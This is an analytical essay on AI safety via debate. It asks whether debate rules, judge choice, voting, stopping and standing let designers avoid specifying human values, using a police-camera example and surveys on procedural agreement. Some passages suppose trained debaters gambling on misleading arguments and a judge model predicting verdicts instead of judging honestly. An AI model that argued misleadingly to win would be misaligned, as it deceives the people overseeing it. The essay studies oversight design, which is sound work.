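Irving and Askell also hope that judging skill carries over from one subject to another. They note that expertise often doesn't, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might. This seems plausible for a skill like noticing that a debater has changed the meaning of a word, which helps in ethics as much as in physics. Such a skill would help people judge moral debates in which someone reasons badly, but it wouldn't help with P and Q, where nobody reasons badly.

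A commenter in an online discussion of human feedback objected to the plan to make people more accurate, arguing that there may be no single standard of accuracy because people's conclusions depend on things like which books they have read and how someone frames an argument. The commenter also asked about people who consider their snap judgments an important part of being human. Training them to override quick reactions would change what they value as well as how well they reason. One of the researchers replied that people still have to check what a system learns about human values, or nobody will know whether it learned them correctly. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't explain how to choose them.

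### Does a model of the judge need a model of human values?

Even with an ideal human judge, a trained model would give most of the verdicts. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that having to align this model before aligning the debaters would be a "problematic bootstrapping issue", and that some other methods for supervising very capable systems may have the same problem.

A check for consistency can't settle the choice between P and Q, though Irving hoped that judging might need little more than that. "P produces more benefit, so choose P" and "the people helped by Q are worse off, so choose Q" are both consistent with the facts. To choose between them as the human judge would, the model needs information about how much weight that judge gives the badly-off.

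The model also has to learn this from a limited number of verdicts. Suppose it sees the human judge pick Q over P. That verdict fits both a judge who counts benefits to the badly-off double and one who counts them ten times over. Now suppose Q gives each of the ten people only 2 units. Doubling makes Q worth 40, so the first judge would switch to P, while multiplying by ten makes it worth 200, so the second would stay with Q. A model that had learned the wrong weight would therefore predict the original verdict correctly but get this one wrong. Further examples could fix the error, but the judge may also weigh harms differently from benefits, or strangers differently from neighbours, and the model would need more examples to learn each of these differences.

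In an online discussion, another commenter turned this into a general objection. A model that can answer "Which answer is better, Alice's or Bob's?" on any subject seems to need a full model of human values, even though the question has only two possible replies. Developers who worried that a system would predict what people say instead of answering honestly would now have the same worry about the judge model, which might predict people's verdicts instead of judging honestly. The commenter was unsure and asked whether predicting the judge might be an easier problem than the original one.

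The model's task may be somewhat easier because the debaters tell it which considerations matter. Bob will mention that the ten people are badly off, and the model only has to predict how the judge will respond. But predicting how people weigh values that someone else has pointed out still requires knowing a great deal about human values, especially if the system is supposed to handle any subject.

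The objection therefore shows that a debate system needs a representation of values. It is weaker against the claim that the designers needn't specify those values. If the model learns a weight of 2 from a judge's verdicts, no designer has to write that number down or even know it.

### Can designers choose a judge without choosing values?

Designers could test candidates only for competence, not for morality. They might ask candidates to summarise both sides of a debate fairly, find a hidden error in a calculation, and change a verdict after learning that it rested on a false statement. These tests have known answers, so they avoid the circularity, and people with very different moral views could agree to use them. Both judges of P and Q would pass, as a neutral test should allow.

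The designers would then choose a judge from those who passed, which they can do without knowing that person's views about the badly-off. This is the most convincing form of the procedural defence so far, because someone who makes it concedes that the judge has values and claims only that the designers don't have to state them.

Debate works particularly well when it is obvious who should judge. If the question is where a traveller should go on holiday, she should judge, because it is her holiday and so her values are the right ones to use. The designers don't need to know in advance whether she prefers heat or cold.

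The city's decision affects 110 people, and the judge may not be one of them. If the designers know how the two candidates would decide, choosing between them amounts to choosing P or Q. The designers could avoid favouring either option by drawing lots among everyone who passed the tests, but the ten badly-off people could still lose their programme because of which judge was drawn. The designers would then have to explain to them why that was a fair way to decide.

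## Which rules of a debate can change its verdict on a moral question?

Drawing lots among competent judges would settle who judges, but the designers would still have to write the rules. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) lists what a designer controls: the question and the permitted answers, the language debaters use, which arguments they may make at each turn, when the debate ends, what the judge gets to check, and how the debaters score. A program can enforce some of these rules, such as a ban on repeating a sentence word for word, but a judge has to notice when a debater repeats a point in new words.

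Kovařík and Carey assess a set of rules by how far the winning answer is from the truth when both debaters play as well as they can. This makes choosing rules a technical problem, as long as someone can define the distance from the truth. For a restaurant recommendation, the distance could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. Kovařík and Carey also mention the question of which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, where people would first have to agree on what counts as a social benefit. So choosing a rule is a value judgment, rather than a technical choice, to the extent that people who accepted all the evidence about accuracy could still disagree about it.

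Changing the rules can change verdicts even when the judges stay the same. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong AI models disagreed and one of them was right. In an ordinary debate, each model had to defend its answer for five turns. In a cooperative version, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak AI judges picked the right answer 49.2% of the time after the debates and 62.1% of the time after the cooperative discussions. On average, at least one verdict in eight changed, although some might also have changed if the same debate had been run again.

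The cooperative models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges then accepted their answer almost every time. Deferring to the models is reasonable on an exam question if they know more than the judge, but on a moral question it would mean that the models' values decided the answer and the judge only approved it.

Jiang and colleagues could tell which rules worked better because they had an answer key. In the following example, which has no answer key, Alice argues that a city should put police cameras in its streets, and Bob argues that it should not. The judges are Maya, Omar and Ruth, and their values stay the same throughout.

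### Voting on the steps or on the conclusion

Alice's case has two premises, and all three judges agree that the city should install cameras only if both are true.

| | A: Cameras would prevent serious crime | B: Preventing it would justify the loss of privacy | C: The city should install cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

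The city installs the cameras if the judges vote on the premises and it draws the conclusion, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion. This is the discursive dilemma, which the three judges who disagreed about Eve's record also faced.

Choosing between these votes is hard to avoid in a debate, because a debate narrows an argument down to one disputed point. Bob needs to refute only one premise, so he attacks either A or B. Whichever he picks, he loses two to one if the judges vote only on that premise, but wins two to one if they hear the same debate and vote on whether to install cameras. The instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" doesn't specify which vote to hold.

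The problem remains with larger panels and longer arguments. Suppose 60% of a large panel accept A, 60% accept B, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then only 36% accept both. If there are seven premises, each with 90% support, and opinions on them are also unrelated, only about 48% of the panel would accept all seven. Protocols that repeatedly break a claim into smaller parts can easily involve more than seven steps.

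Which vote is more accurate depends on whether both premises are true. Suppose that A and B have right answers and that each judge gets each of them right 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right result 61% of the time and voting on the conclusion 49%. If only one is true, the figures are 83% and 89%. Voting on the premises therefore leads to the approval of more justified cameras, but also more unjustified ones. Calculating the percentages is a technical matter, but designers also have to decide whether it is worse to approve unjustified cameras or to reject justified ones.

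Irving had this contradiction in mind when he told the Future of Life Institute that developers face a "commutativity question". Two operations commute if their order makes no difference, and the operations here are voting and reaching reflective equilibrium. Suppose Maya, Omar and Ruth have each already reached reflective equilibrium, so further reflection wouldn't change their views. If they reflect first and then vote, the city rejects the cameras.

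If the group votes first, it accepts A and B but rejects C, and then has to reflect on how to make these results consistent. It could accept the cameras after all or reject one of the premises. Each result won by two votes to one, so the size of the majority doesn't show which to change. Reflecting first respects each person's complete view. Voting on the premises first gives the city reasons it can explain to residents, whereas a city that rejects the cameras has to admit that a majority of its judges accepted each premise in their favour. Irving said that technical safety work mixes with policy at this point.

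Irving and colleagues also suggest giving better judges extra weight as a remedy for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already accept its conclusion. With three judges, extra weight removes the contradiction only if one judge can outvote the other two together. If Maya's vote counts three times, for example, the cameras win every vote.

### When can a debater win by pleading ignorance?

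Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, a debater who claims not to know the answer must show that the question is too hard, and sometimes it can prove this. Suppose Alice claims that a Go position is too complicated to resolve within 100 moves. She and Bob can play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her loss. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice was right.

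Demonstrating ignorance about where to go on holiday is harder. Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge considers comparable to every advantage of Alaska she names. A debater could also say that safety and privacy are too different to compare. This plea could succeed on most hard moral questions if judges may treat some goods as incomparable, but it fails if the instructions require them to compare everything. Philosophers disagree about whether incomparable goods exist, so whoever writes the instructions takes a side in a dispute about values.

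Even when everyone agrees that a comparison is possible, the rules have to set how confident a judge must be to pick a side. Suppose that after the debate, Maya is 60% confident that the city should install the cameras. She votes yes if the rules require her to pick the likelier answer, but she answers "unknown" if they require 80% confidence.

The standard depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *h* be the harm of installing cameras wrongly, *r* the harm of rejecting them wrongly, and *p* Maya's confidence that the city should install them. The expected harm of installing is (1 − *p*)*h*, and the expected harm of rejecting is *pr*. Installing is the better bet when

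*p* > *h* / (*h* + *r*).

A 50% standard implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, while an 80% standard implies that wrongly installing cameras is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them. At 60% confidence, Maya should favour the cameras only if wrongly installing them is less than one and a half times as bad as wrongly rejecting them. Researchers can test whether people who say they are 60% confident are right 60% of the time, at least on questions with known answers. They can't use the same method to discover how bad wrongly installing cameras is relative to wrongly rejecting them (the ratio of *h* to *r*). Omar, who cares more about privacy, would set this ratio higher than Maya would.

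Irving and colleagues acknowledge that designers can detect only some failures of this rule. They would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice a debater who should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing this out. Designers who adjust the standard whenever they see a failure will tend to lower it, because unnecessary pleas of ignorance are easier to notice than missing ones.

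Irving hoped debaters would plead ignorance where people disagree too much, but someone would have to decide how much disagreement that is. A two-to-one split on a panel might or might not count as too much.

### When should the debate stop?

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai compares philosophy to a debate that is interminable both in time and in the number of rounds. He suggests that a problem's difficulty could be measured by how many rounds of debate would be enough to solve it, and he expects philosophy to be very hard by any such measure. If that is right, a limit on the number of statements will often end a moral debate while there are still good arguments left to make.

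The number of statements allowed can change the verdict. Alice tells Maya that the cameras would prevent 50 assaults a year, and Maya leans towards yes. Bob replies that police officers elsewhere have used cameras to follow former partners, and she leans towards no. Alice promises that the city would delete footage after a day, and Maya leans towards yes again. Bob then points out that a day is long enough to find out where someone lives, and she returns to no. Maya would therefore approve the cameras if the debate ended after three statements, but reject them if it ended after four.

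Irving and colleagues would take this as a sign that the debate isn't working. They want further argument to be unconvincing by the final statement, and suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points to check this. This would reveal Maya's changes of mind. A stable opinion is weaker evidence that the debate is working, because a judge who ignored every argument would also pass the check. Designers also have to decide what to do when a debate fails the check. They could extend the debate, declare the answer unknown or accept the last verdict, and each option could lead to a different decision about the cameras.

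As in the holiday debate, a judge's confidence doesn't show when to stop. Kovařík and Carey study a simplified debate in which the world consists of separate features and each debater reveals one per turn. In one example, the answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, and the judge expects any unrevealed feature to be absent. Whenever a debater reveals another feature that is present, the judge switches sides and is again very confident. The truth wins if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature alone, but if there is one more relevant feature than each debater has turns, the result can be as wrong as possible.

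Debates work better when arguments are independent pieces of evidence whose strengths add up. Kovařík and Carey think this is often a fair approximation for decisions such as which car to buy. If both debaters present their strongest arguments first, designers can stop the debate once the losing side can't catch up. Suppose Bob trails by 5 points, his last argument was worth 1, and he has four arguments left. Each is worth at most 1 point, so he can't close the gap.

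Moral arguments often can't be added together like this. If Bob's next argument persuades Maya that the police need people's consent to watch them, it changes how much weight she gives to what Alice has already said about preventing assaults. Designers who used the points calculation would have stopped the debate before Bob could make that argument.

Bob also benefited from having the last word. Kovařík and Carey recommend checking whether the debaters' scores change much when they speak in the opposite order. If they do, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. To offset this advantage, Irving and colleagues suggest letting the debaters speak simultaneously, asking the judge to compare two debates held in opposite orders, or giving extra points to the disadvantaged side, as in Go. Speaking order comes closest to a purely technical choice, since hardly anyone has a moral reason to want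 Alice or Bob to speak last.

The length of a debate has a more worrying effect on what debaters can argue. In an online discussion with Irving and colleagues, a commenter warned that short debates favour answers that need only short arguments. For example, if the debaters write software and can't explain good design in the space available, they will compete on size and speed, which are easier to argue about but probably not what the judge wanted. Irving agreed about the bias, but said one could also call it a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of". He thought the important question was whether the bias produced misleading answers or just less precise ones, including "I don't know".

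In the camera debate, Alice can state the number of assaults in one sentence, but Bob might need twenty statements to explain how people gradually behave differently when they know the police are watching. A tight limit on length helps the side whose benefits are easy to count. If Bob only has time to say that the harm is hard to describe, "unknown" would be a less precise but honest answer, while "yes" would be misleading because the judges never heard his case.

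### Which arguments are out of bounds?

Irving and colleagues recommend penalizing misleading statements even if the debate then doesn't answer the original question. They warn that judges may find it unnatural for one exposed flaw to decide a debate. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one.

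For example, suppose Bob tells the judges about a woman whose former husband, a police officer, used street cameras to track her. He also claims that three-quarters of residents oppose cameras, but Alice shows that the figure comes from a survey of a campaign group's own members. Under the strict rule, Bob loses and the city installs cameras, although nobody has answered his point about the woman. Under a more lenient rule, the judges could ignore the survey, weigh the remaining arguments and vote for Bob.

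The strict rule lets a short debate stand in for a long one, because debaters who can lose over one exposed flaw have a reason to avoid flaws everywhere. The rule makes good sense once both debaters play well. Until then, the people Bob speaks for can lose because of his mistake, which some of them would reasonably call unfair.

The scoring rule also affects how willing debaters are to mislead. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind may start a large fight, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. A losing debater could gamble on a dubious story for the same reason. Suppose Bob has a 20% chance of winning if he argues carefully and a 30% chance if he gambles. If only winning counts, he should gamble. Suppose instead that the judge gives scores from −1 to 1, and careful argument earns Bob −0.2 on average. The gamble earns 0.2 when it works and −0.8 when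 it doesn't, an average of −0.5, so he should argue carefully. But graded scores require judges to say how much better one moral case is than another, and people who agree on the winner may disagree about the margin.

Designers could go further and ban emotional appeals, but this could make some judges less accurate. Irving and colleagues cite a study by Goel and Vartanian in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias.

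People can also disagree on moral grounds about what counts as misleading. The woman's story is true, but cases like hers may be rare. If the right decision depends on the total effect on everyone, her story could mislead the judges by making a rare harm seem common. If each person has a right not to be tracked, a single case may be what the judges need to hear about. Maya might dismiss the story as an anecdote, while Omar treats it as the strongest evidence in the debate. A general ban on misleading statements doesn't resolve this disagreement, and a more precise ban would have to favour one of these views.

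Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that it could be harder to judge than the original question. Here the second debate would largely repeat the original question, because judging the story's fairness requires deciding whether rights or totals matter more.

### Whose interests count?

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines proposals to have AI act on the combined ethical views of society, including coherent extrapolated volition. Baum argues that society has no single combined view for an AI to find. Designers first have to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The same decisions arise in debate, where the rules determine whose interests the debaters may appeal to and whose verdicts train the system.

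**Standing**, or whose interests count, can change the result even with a single judge. Suppose Maya thinks that preventing 30 assaults a year would justify the loss of privacy, but preventing 20 would not. The cameras would prevent 50 assaults in the city, but 35 of those would happen in the neighbouring town instead. If the question is what would be best for the city's residents, Alice can claim all 50 and wins. If the neighbours' interests count too, she can claim only 15 and loses. Researchers can estimate how many assaults would move to the next town, but whether the city owes its neighbours anything is a moral question, and the person who words the debate question may settle it without noticing.

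**Measurement** matters because people's opinions change. On the conclusion, Maya votes yes and Omar votes no, so Ruth has the deciding vote. Suppose she opposes the cameras before the debate, supports them at the end and opposes them again a week later. Under the usual rules of debate, she gives her verdict at the end. One could defend this by showing that people's beliefs about crime are most accurate when the evidence is fresh. But if Ruth's beliefs about crime stay the same and only her feelings about privacy change, someone has to decide which of her opinions best represents her values.

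Aggregation can happen without a formal vote. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, such as combining several values in one decision, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. They observe that alignment methods tend to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly.

A debate can require each judge to weigh safety against privacy, and a model trained on all the judges' verdicts then combines them. If the model learns to predict the most common verdict on each transcript, it applies majority rule even if nobody chose that rule. If Maya judged twice as many debates as Omar or Ruth, the model would also learn more from her verdicts. An engineer might see this as using the available data, while Omar could reasonably see it as giving Maya extra votes.

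People could also manipulate the combined view. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could influence society's values to bias an AI system that follows them. For instance, a camera manufacturer could encourage its employees to volunteer as judges, or run advertisements in the months before the city recruits them. Designers could screen out the employees fairly easily. Advertising is harder to deal with because designers would have to say which influences on people's values are legitimate.

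### How many verdicts would stay the same?

A defender of debate could reply that the camera example is unusual because it depends on a closely divided panel. If all three judges firmly accepted both premises, it wouldn't matter which vote they held. Few people would support letting the police sell footage to burglars, whatever the speaking order or the standard of confidence. If most moral questions get the same verdict under every sensible set of rules, designers can usually choose rules for convenience without favouring anyone's values.

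This seems to me the best reply available, and researchers could measure how far it is true:

1. Choose a sample of moral questions in advance, and record how much people disagree about each one before any debate.
2. Ask people with different moral views which rules they consider sensible. Two options each for voting, confidence, length, speaking order, emotional appeals and standing would give 2⁶ = 64 sets of rules.
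3. Recruit one pool of judges and assign them to the sets of rules at random. Someone who has already heard a debate can't come to the same question fresh.
4. Run each question several times under each set of rules, and record the most common verdict.
5. Calculate the share of questions whose most common verdict is the same under all 64 sets.

The repetition in step 4 is essential. If random variation changed 5% of verdicts, a question whose usual verdict never depended on the rules would have only about a 4% chance of getting the same verdict in one debate under each of the 64 sets of rules. Running many debates is expensive, so researchers might start with one standard set and change one rule at a time. That would need only seven sets and would show which rules matter most on their own, but it would miss the effects of combined changes, such as a longer debate that changes the verdict only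 when judges need 80% confidence.

The result would depend heavily on the choice of questions. A sample full of questions like whether to sell footage to burglars would produce a high share and reveal little, so researchers should report the share separately for questions that people disagree about at the start. The result would also depend on the choice of rules, since adding another set can lower the share but never raise it. A designer who considers only one view of standing sensible won't find out how many verdicts depend on that view.

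A stable verdict can also be wrong. It could stay the same under every change to the rules because every judge in the pool cares too little about people in the next town. But designers could still use stability to find where they need to justify their choice of rules. If 90% of the disputed questions kept the same verdict, the designers could leave the choice between rules open for those questions. For the other 10%, they would have to explain to the people who lost why the chosen rules were fair.

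## Is a procedure easier to specify and agree on than values?

Designers who must justify their rules to the people who lost under them might say that a list of values would have been even harder to defend. They can concede that every procedure contains some values and claim only that a procedure is easier to get right. That depends on how much the designers have to write down, how many people accept it, how much harm a small mistake does, and how easily someone can correct it later.

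### Which is shorter to write down?

The 2018 debate game can be described in five short steps. A will can be short in the same way. A woman with a thousand books could list who should get each one, or she could write "My sister will divide the books as she thinks best." This sentence refers to her sister's judgment without describing it, and it can replace the list because the sister exists, knows the family and is willing to do the work.

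But designers can also refer to someone's values without describing them. "Do whatever Maya thinks best" is shorter than any debate protocol. So debate is brief because it refers to values in this way, and other schemes can be just as brief. The debate protocol adds a way of finding out what Maya thinks.

The protocol can be short partly because the trained system gets the missing information about values from a large amount of training data. Much of that information comes from judges' verdicts. Each verdict picks one of two debaters, so it supplies at most one bit of information, and *k* verdicts can distinguish at most 2ᵏ judges. If judges could differ on 20 separate yes-or-no questions about values, there would be 2²⁰ (about a million) possible judges, and a system that started with no idea which one it was learning from would need at least 20 verdicts to find out. Language models already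 contain a good deal of information about people, so they should need fewer verdicts to learn the values of a judge with ordinary views. But real judges differ on far more than 20 questions, and often by degree.

Pointing to what someone thinks also requires them to have a definite view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. If Maya has no settled view of police cameras until someone asks her, "what Maya thinks" doesn't refer to anything yet. A debate protocol avoids this problem by specifying her view at a particular moment, just after the last statement. This makes the instruction precise, but only because the designers chose that moment.

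Training on verdicts does save the designers one very hard task, which is separating what a judge values from the mistakes the judge makes. Many AI researchers model human choice with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give as

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[*U*(*c*)]).

*P*(*c*) is the probability that someone makes choice *c*, E[*U*(*c*)] is how much they can expect to value the result, and β is how reliably they choose what they value. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in expected value. If Maya votes for cameras in 73% of similar debates, that product is about 1, because ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. She could mildly prefer cameras and vote reliably, or strongly prefer them and vote erratically. If β can be negative, she could also oppose cameras and tend to vote against her own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by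 Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such absurd-sounding readings.

A designer who trains directly on Maya's votes doesn't have to choose between these explanations. The choice becomes necessary if the designer wants her values "suitably corrected by reflection", as Irving and Askell do, because correcting a vote requires knowing which part of it was a mistake.

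Designers have to write much less to specify a debate procedure than to specify human values. But the judge's values remain unspecified, and how much that matters depends on the question. A traveller judging a debate about her own holiday has no reason to want a description of her values, while Omar, who lost his privacy because of Maya's vote, has a good reason to want one of Maya's.

### Do people agree on procedures?

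People who will never agree about abortion might still agree on how their society should decide about it. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) tested this idea on about 1,000 online workers in the United States. Barnes ran the debate experiments at OpenAI.

The participants disagreed strongly about particular moral questions. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. About 15% strongly agreed that it is immoral to stop people crossing a country's border, and about 28% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who accepted early abortion said they would still accept it if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious.

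The researchers then asked how far participants agreed with seven ways of finishing the sentence "A good social policy ...". On average, participants agreed that a good policy:

- comes from a representative body such as an elected government
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree
- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
- maximises happiness
- is one that most people consent to.

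Participants were closer to neutral, though still positive, about policies made by world-class experts and policies their friends and family agree with. When they had to pick a favourite, democracy came first.

Participants answered again for an imagined future society in which everyone is smarter than the smartest people today, has all their physical needs met and wants to find the best solution. Support rose for every mechanism. It fell when the researchers added that the society would reach the opposite conclusion to the participant's own, and fell further when the disagreement was about abortion. Even then, participants on average supported every mechanism except the approval of friends and family.

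This is encouraging for the procedural defence, but less than it first appears, because participants expected every mechanism to arrive at something a little closer to their own views. Those who expected this more strongly tended to support the mechanism more, but all the correlations were below 0.5, so wishful thinking explains only part of the support. The researchers also point out that survey respondents tend to say they agree.

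The survey also compared specific moral questions with very general procedures. People disagree on questions like "Is early abortion immoral?", whereas almost anyone can approve of elected government before hearing who may vote or what majority a law needs. A fairer test would compare abortion with a disputed voting rule, or elected government with a general value such as "suffering is bad". The survey partly did this, because one of its seven endings, "maximises happiness", is a substantive value, and participants agreed with it too. So the survey may mainly show that people agree more about general statements than about particular cases.

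People can also approve of several mechanisms without agreeing on which one to use. If experts would install the police cameras and an elected council would reject them, someone who approves of both experts and elections hasn't said whose decision should prevail.

### What happens when people can foresee the result?

In a follow-up study, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to eliminate this support. Changing the wording of the questions made little difference. Support fell when they told participants that a mechanism would reach the opposite of their view on abortion, when the decision-makers had different politics or moral views, and when they reminded participants that people have flaws. It fell sharply when AI systems replaced the people in the ideal future society, even though the researchers described the AIs as equally clever and well-intentioned.

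Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people judge a mechanism partly by its results and partly by who runs it. They remain fairly optimistic, and suggest that people will give up power to a mechanism if trustworthy humans control it. Debate has a human judge, which should help. But a model of the judge would give most of the verdicts, and the finished system would usually answer without a debate. None of the survey questions covered that arrangement. The question about debate concerned well-intentioned experts, whereas debaters in AI safety via debate are trained to win.

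In a third survey, from 2023, the same group asked another 1,000 Americans what instructions a very capable AI should follow. The most popular option was to have it think through many possible outcomes and choose the best one for society, and the least popular was to let the company that built it decide. Debate could look like either option, depending on whether people notice that a company chooses the judges.

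Agreement on a procedure can also weaken before anyone knows the results, because someone has to say what the procedure is for. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) compares several kinds of AI tool for helping people deliberate. Some are designed to move participants towards the middle of a scale. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group to endorse, is designed to find wording that most of the group can accept while taking account of minority criticism. Other tools are meant to improve each person's own moral reasoning. If two people leave a discussion of abortion with the same views but better arguments for them, the discussion has improved their reasoning but failed to move them towards the middle.

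Even widely admired procedural values may conflict with what participants want. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists equal voice, mutual respect and reasoned justification as values that AI systems that facilitate deliberation need, but notes that these may conflict with people's evident desire to be validated and avoid conflict. If satisfaction were the only test, someone who enjoys discussions more when nobody challenges them would not choose debate.

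### Can anyone police only the process?

American constitutional lawyers have had a very similar argument about courts. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that unelected judges shouldn't strike down laws by appealing to fundamental values, because they have no reliable way to discover those values and elected representatives are better placed to choose between them. He thought courts should make sure that the political process works and leave its results alone.

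Ely thought the process could fail in two ways. People in power might block "the channels of political change" to stay there, or a majority's representatives might systematically disadvantage a minority out of hostility or prejudice (summarised in Brest, 1981, *The Substance of Process*). Ely believed courts could correct both failures without deciding which policies are good.

Laurence Tribe, another constitutional scholar, replied in "The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories" (1980) that choosing which processes to protect already requires substantive values. For instance, a court can't protect everyone's right to vote without deciding who "everyone" includes, and people disagree about whether it should include prisoners or 16-year-olds.

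Brest made a related objection using the example of burglars. Courts following Ely would be suspicious of laws that burden a group facing widespread hostility. Burglars are such a group, but Ely thought laws against burglary would survive because they obviously serve an important goal. He also thought a legislature could outlaw gay sex if it sincerely believed the act was immoral, since courts had to accept its moral judgments. Brest answered that people had once sincerely defended segregation on moral grounds too, and that prejudiced people easily find moral reasons for their prejudices. A court that accepts every sincere moral belief will therefore uphold some laws that stem from prejudice, while a court that accepts none will have trouble explaining why the state may punish burglary. A court that accepts only some of these beliefs has to judge values again to choose among them.

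Designers of debate face this problem when they try to remove prejudice from the judging. Suppose a family asks a debate system whom to hire as a childminder, and the human judge votes against one applicant because he has burgled houses and against another because he is gay. Rerunning each debate with that one fact changed, as in the résumé experiment, might reveal both influences on the judge. But to know which one to remove, the designers also need to believe that a criminal record may count against a childminder and that sexual orientation may not. Most people who build AI systems today would probably find that obvious, but it was much more controversial in 1981.

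Brest also pointed out the reverse, that lawyers can often restate a complaint about values as a complaint about process. Opponents of a marijuana ban could say that it violates personal freedom, or that it reflects a failure of representation because most legislators don't smoke marijuana and are prejudiced against people who do. After losing the camera debate, Omar could stop arguing about privacy and object instead that the panel included nobody whom the police had ever followed. He might be right, but he would be continuing his dispute about privacy as a dispute about who should judge, and people who had agreed on the procedure beforehand might now disagree about it.

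The comparison with courts is a weaker objection to debate when the question is factual. Brest's examples involve prejudice and moral disagreement, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Policing the process can help a lot with factual questions. If Bob misquotes a survey about police cameras, for example, the designers can penalise him without taking a view on privacy.

Debate is also in a weaker position than Ely's courts. Ely wanted judges to defer to representatives whom voters had chosen and could remove, under a constitution that already existed. AI designers would be deferring to debate judges they had recruited themselves, under rules they had written. Even someone who agrees with Ely about courts would therefore need another reason to accept debate's verdicts.

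Neither Tribe's objection nor Brest's shows that every procedure needs as many value judgments as a full moral theory. Brest says that policing the process requires judgments "not different in kind or scope" from those Ely wanted to avoid. That seems plausible for the constitutional cases he discusses, because people bring cases to court when they disagree, but many questions for an AI system are much less contentious.

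### Could people agree on fair principles instead?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) wants designers to identify principles that people with different beliefs widely regard as fair, and he considers letting people vote on those principles. He calls alignment "political not metaphysical" and doesn't think designers need to find the true moral theory and program it into a machine.

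Gabriel's approach lets designers defend debate on the grounds that people with very different values all regard its rules as fair, without claiming that its verdicts are morally true. But it also gives them less reason to prefer procedures, because people can agree that substantive principles are fair too. Christians, Muslims and atheists could all endorse the principle that an AI system shouldn't disadvantage job applicants because of their religion, and designers could write it down without holding any debates.

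Widely acceptable principles can be too vague to help. Almost everyone could endorse "Respect both safety and privacy", but it doesn't help the city decide about cameras. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models can fail in the same way. They may smooth over a real disagreement or retreat to safe abstractions that don't settle "whose interests must yield". A debate at least ends in a decision, but the person whose interests yield may then stop supporting the rules.

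One way to get more definite agreement is to seek it on fewer questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in it. People who disagree about distributive justice might agree that a travel assistant should follow the traveller's preferences and mention the risks. Debate's designers could do this by writing separate instructions for each role. This would help least with a system that advises a city, since its role includes the disputes that people can't settle.

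Schuster and Kilov are more pessimistic. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, they argue that leading alignment methods fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement, and they present this as a challenge of both epistemic justification and political legitimacy. To meet both parts of the challenge, debate would have to give Omar a reason to think the verdict for cameras is probably correct, and a reason to accept it even if he still thinks it is wrong.

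If honest debaters usually win factual arguments, debate can meet the epistemic challenge on whether cameras prevent assaults. It helps less on whether preventing assaults justifies the loss of privacy, because Omar already understands Maya's reasons and weighs them differently, so her vote gives him little new evidence. The political challenge requires something outside the debate, such as a vote on the rules or a right to appeal. Both challenges also apply to written values, and an elected council that adopted a list of values might meet the political one better than a company that ran debates.

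The procedure's advantage in winning agreement is smaller than its defenders suggest. People who disagree about abortion accept a general way of deciding more readily than they accept the other side's answer, but they also accept many general values. Their support for the procedure falls when they learn who will decide and what the decision will be, and people in a real dispute usually know both.

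### Which does less harm when it is slightly wrong?

A small error in a written list of values can do almost no harm or a lot of harm, depending on the type of error. Suppose a city divides 100 units of effort between safety, *s*, and privacy, *p*, and the true value of the result is √*s* + √*p*, so each extra unit of either adds less value than the last. The best division is 50 units each, with a value of about 14.14.

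| What the designers wrote | What the system chooses | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*s* + √*p* | 50 safety, 50 privacy | 14.14 | None |
| 1.1√*s* + √*p* | About 55 safety, 45 privacy | 14.13 | About 0.1% |
| √*s* | 100 safety, 0 privacy | 10.00 | About 29% |

In this example, giving safety 10% too much weight hardly matters, but forgetting privacy does a lot of harm. People who try to write down everything they value will almost certainly forget something, so omissions are a serious problem for lists of values.

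Debate is much better than a list at handling values the designers forget. They don't have to think of privacy in advance, because Bob will bring it up if it helps him win. I think this is one of the best reasons to prefer debate. But mentioning privacy helps Bob only if the judge cares about it.

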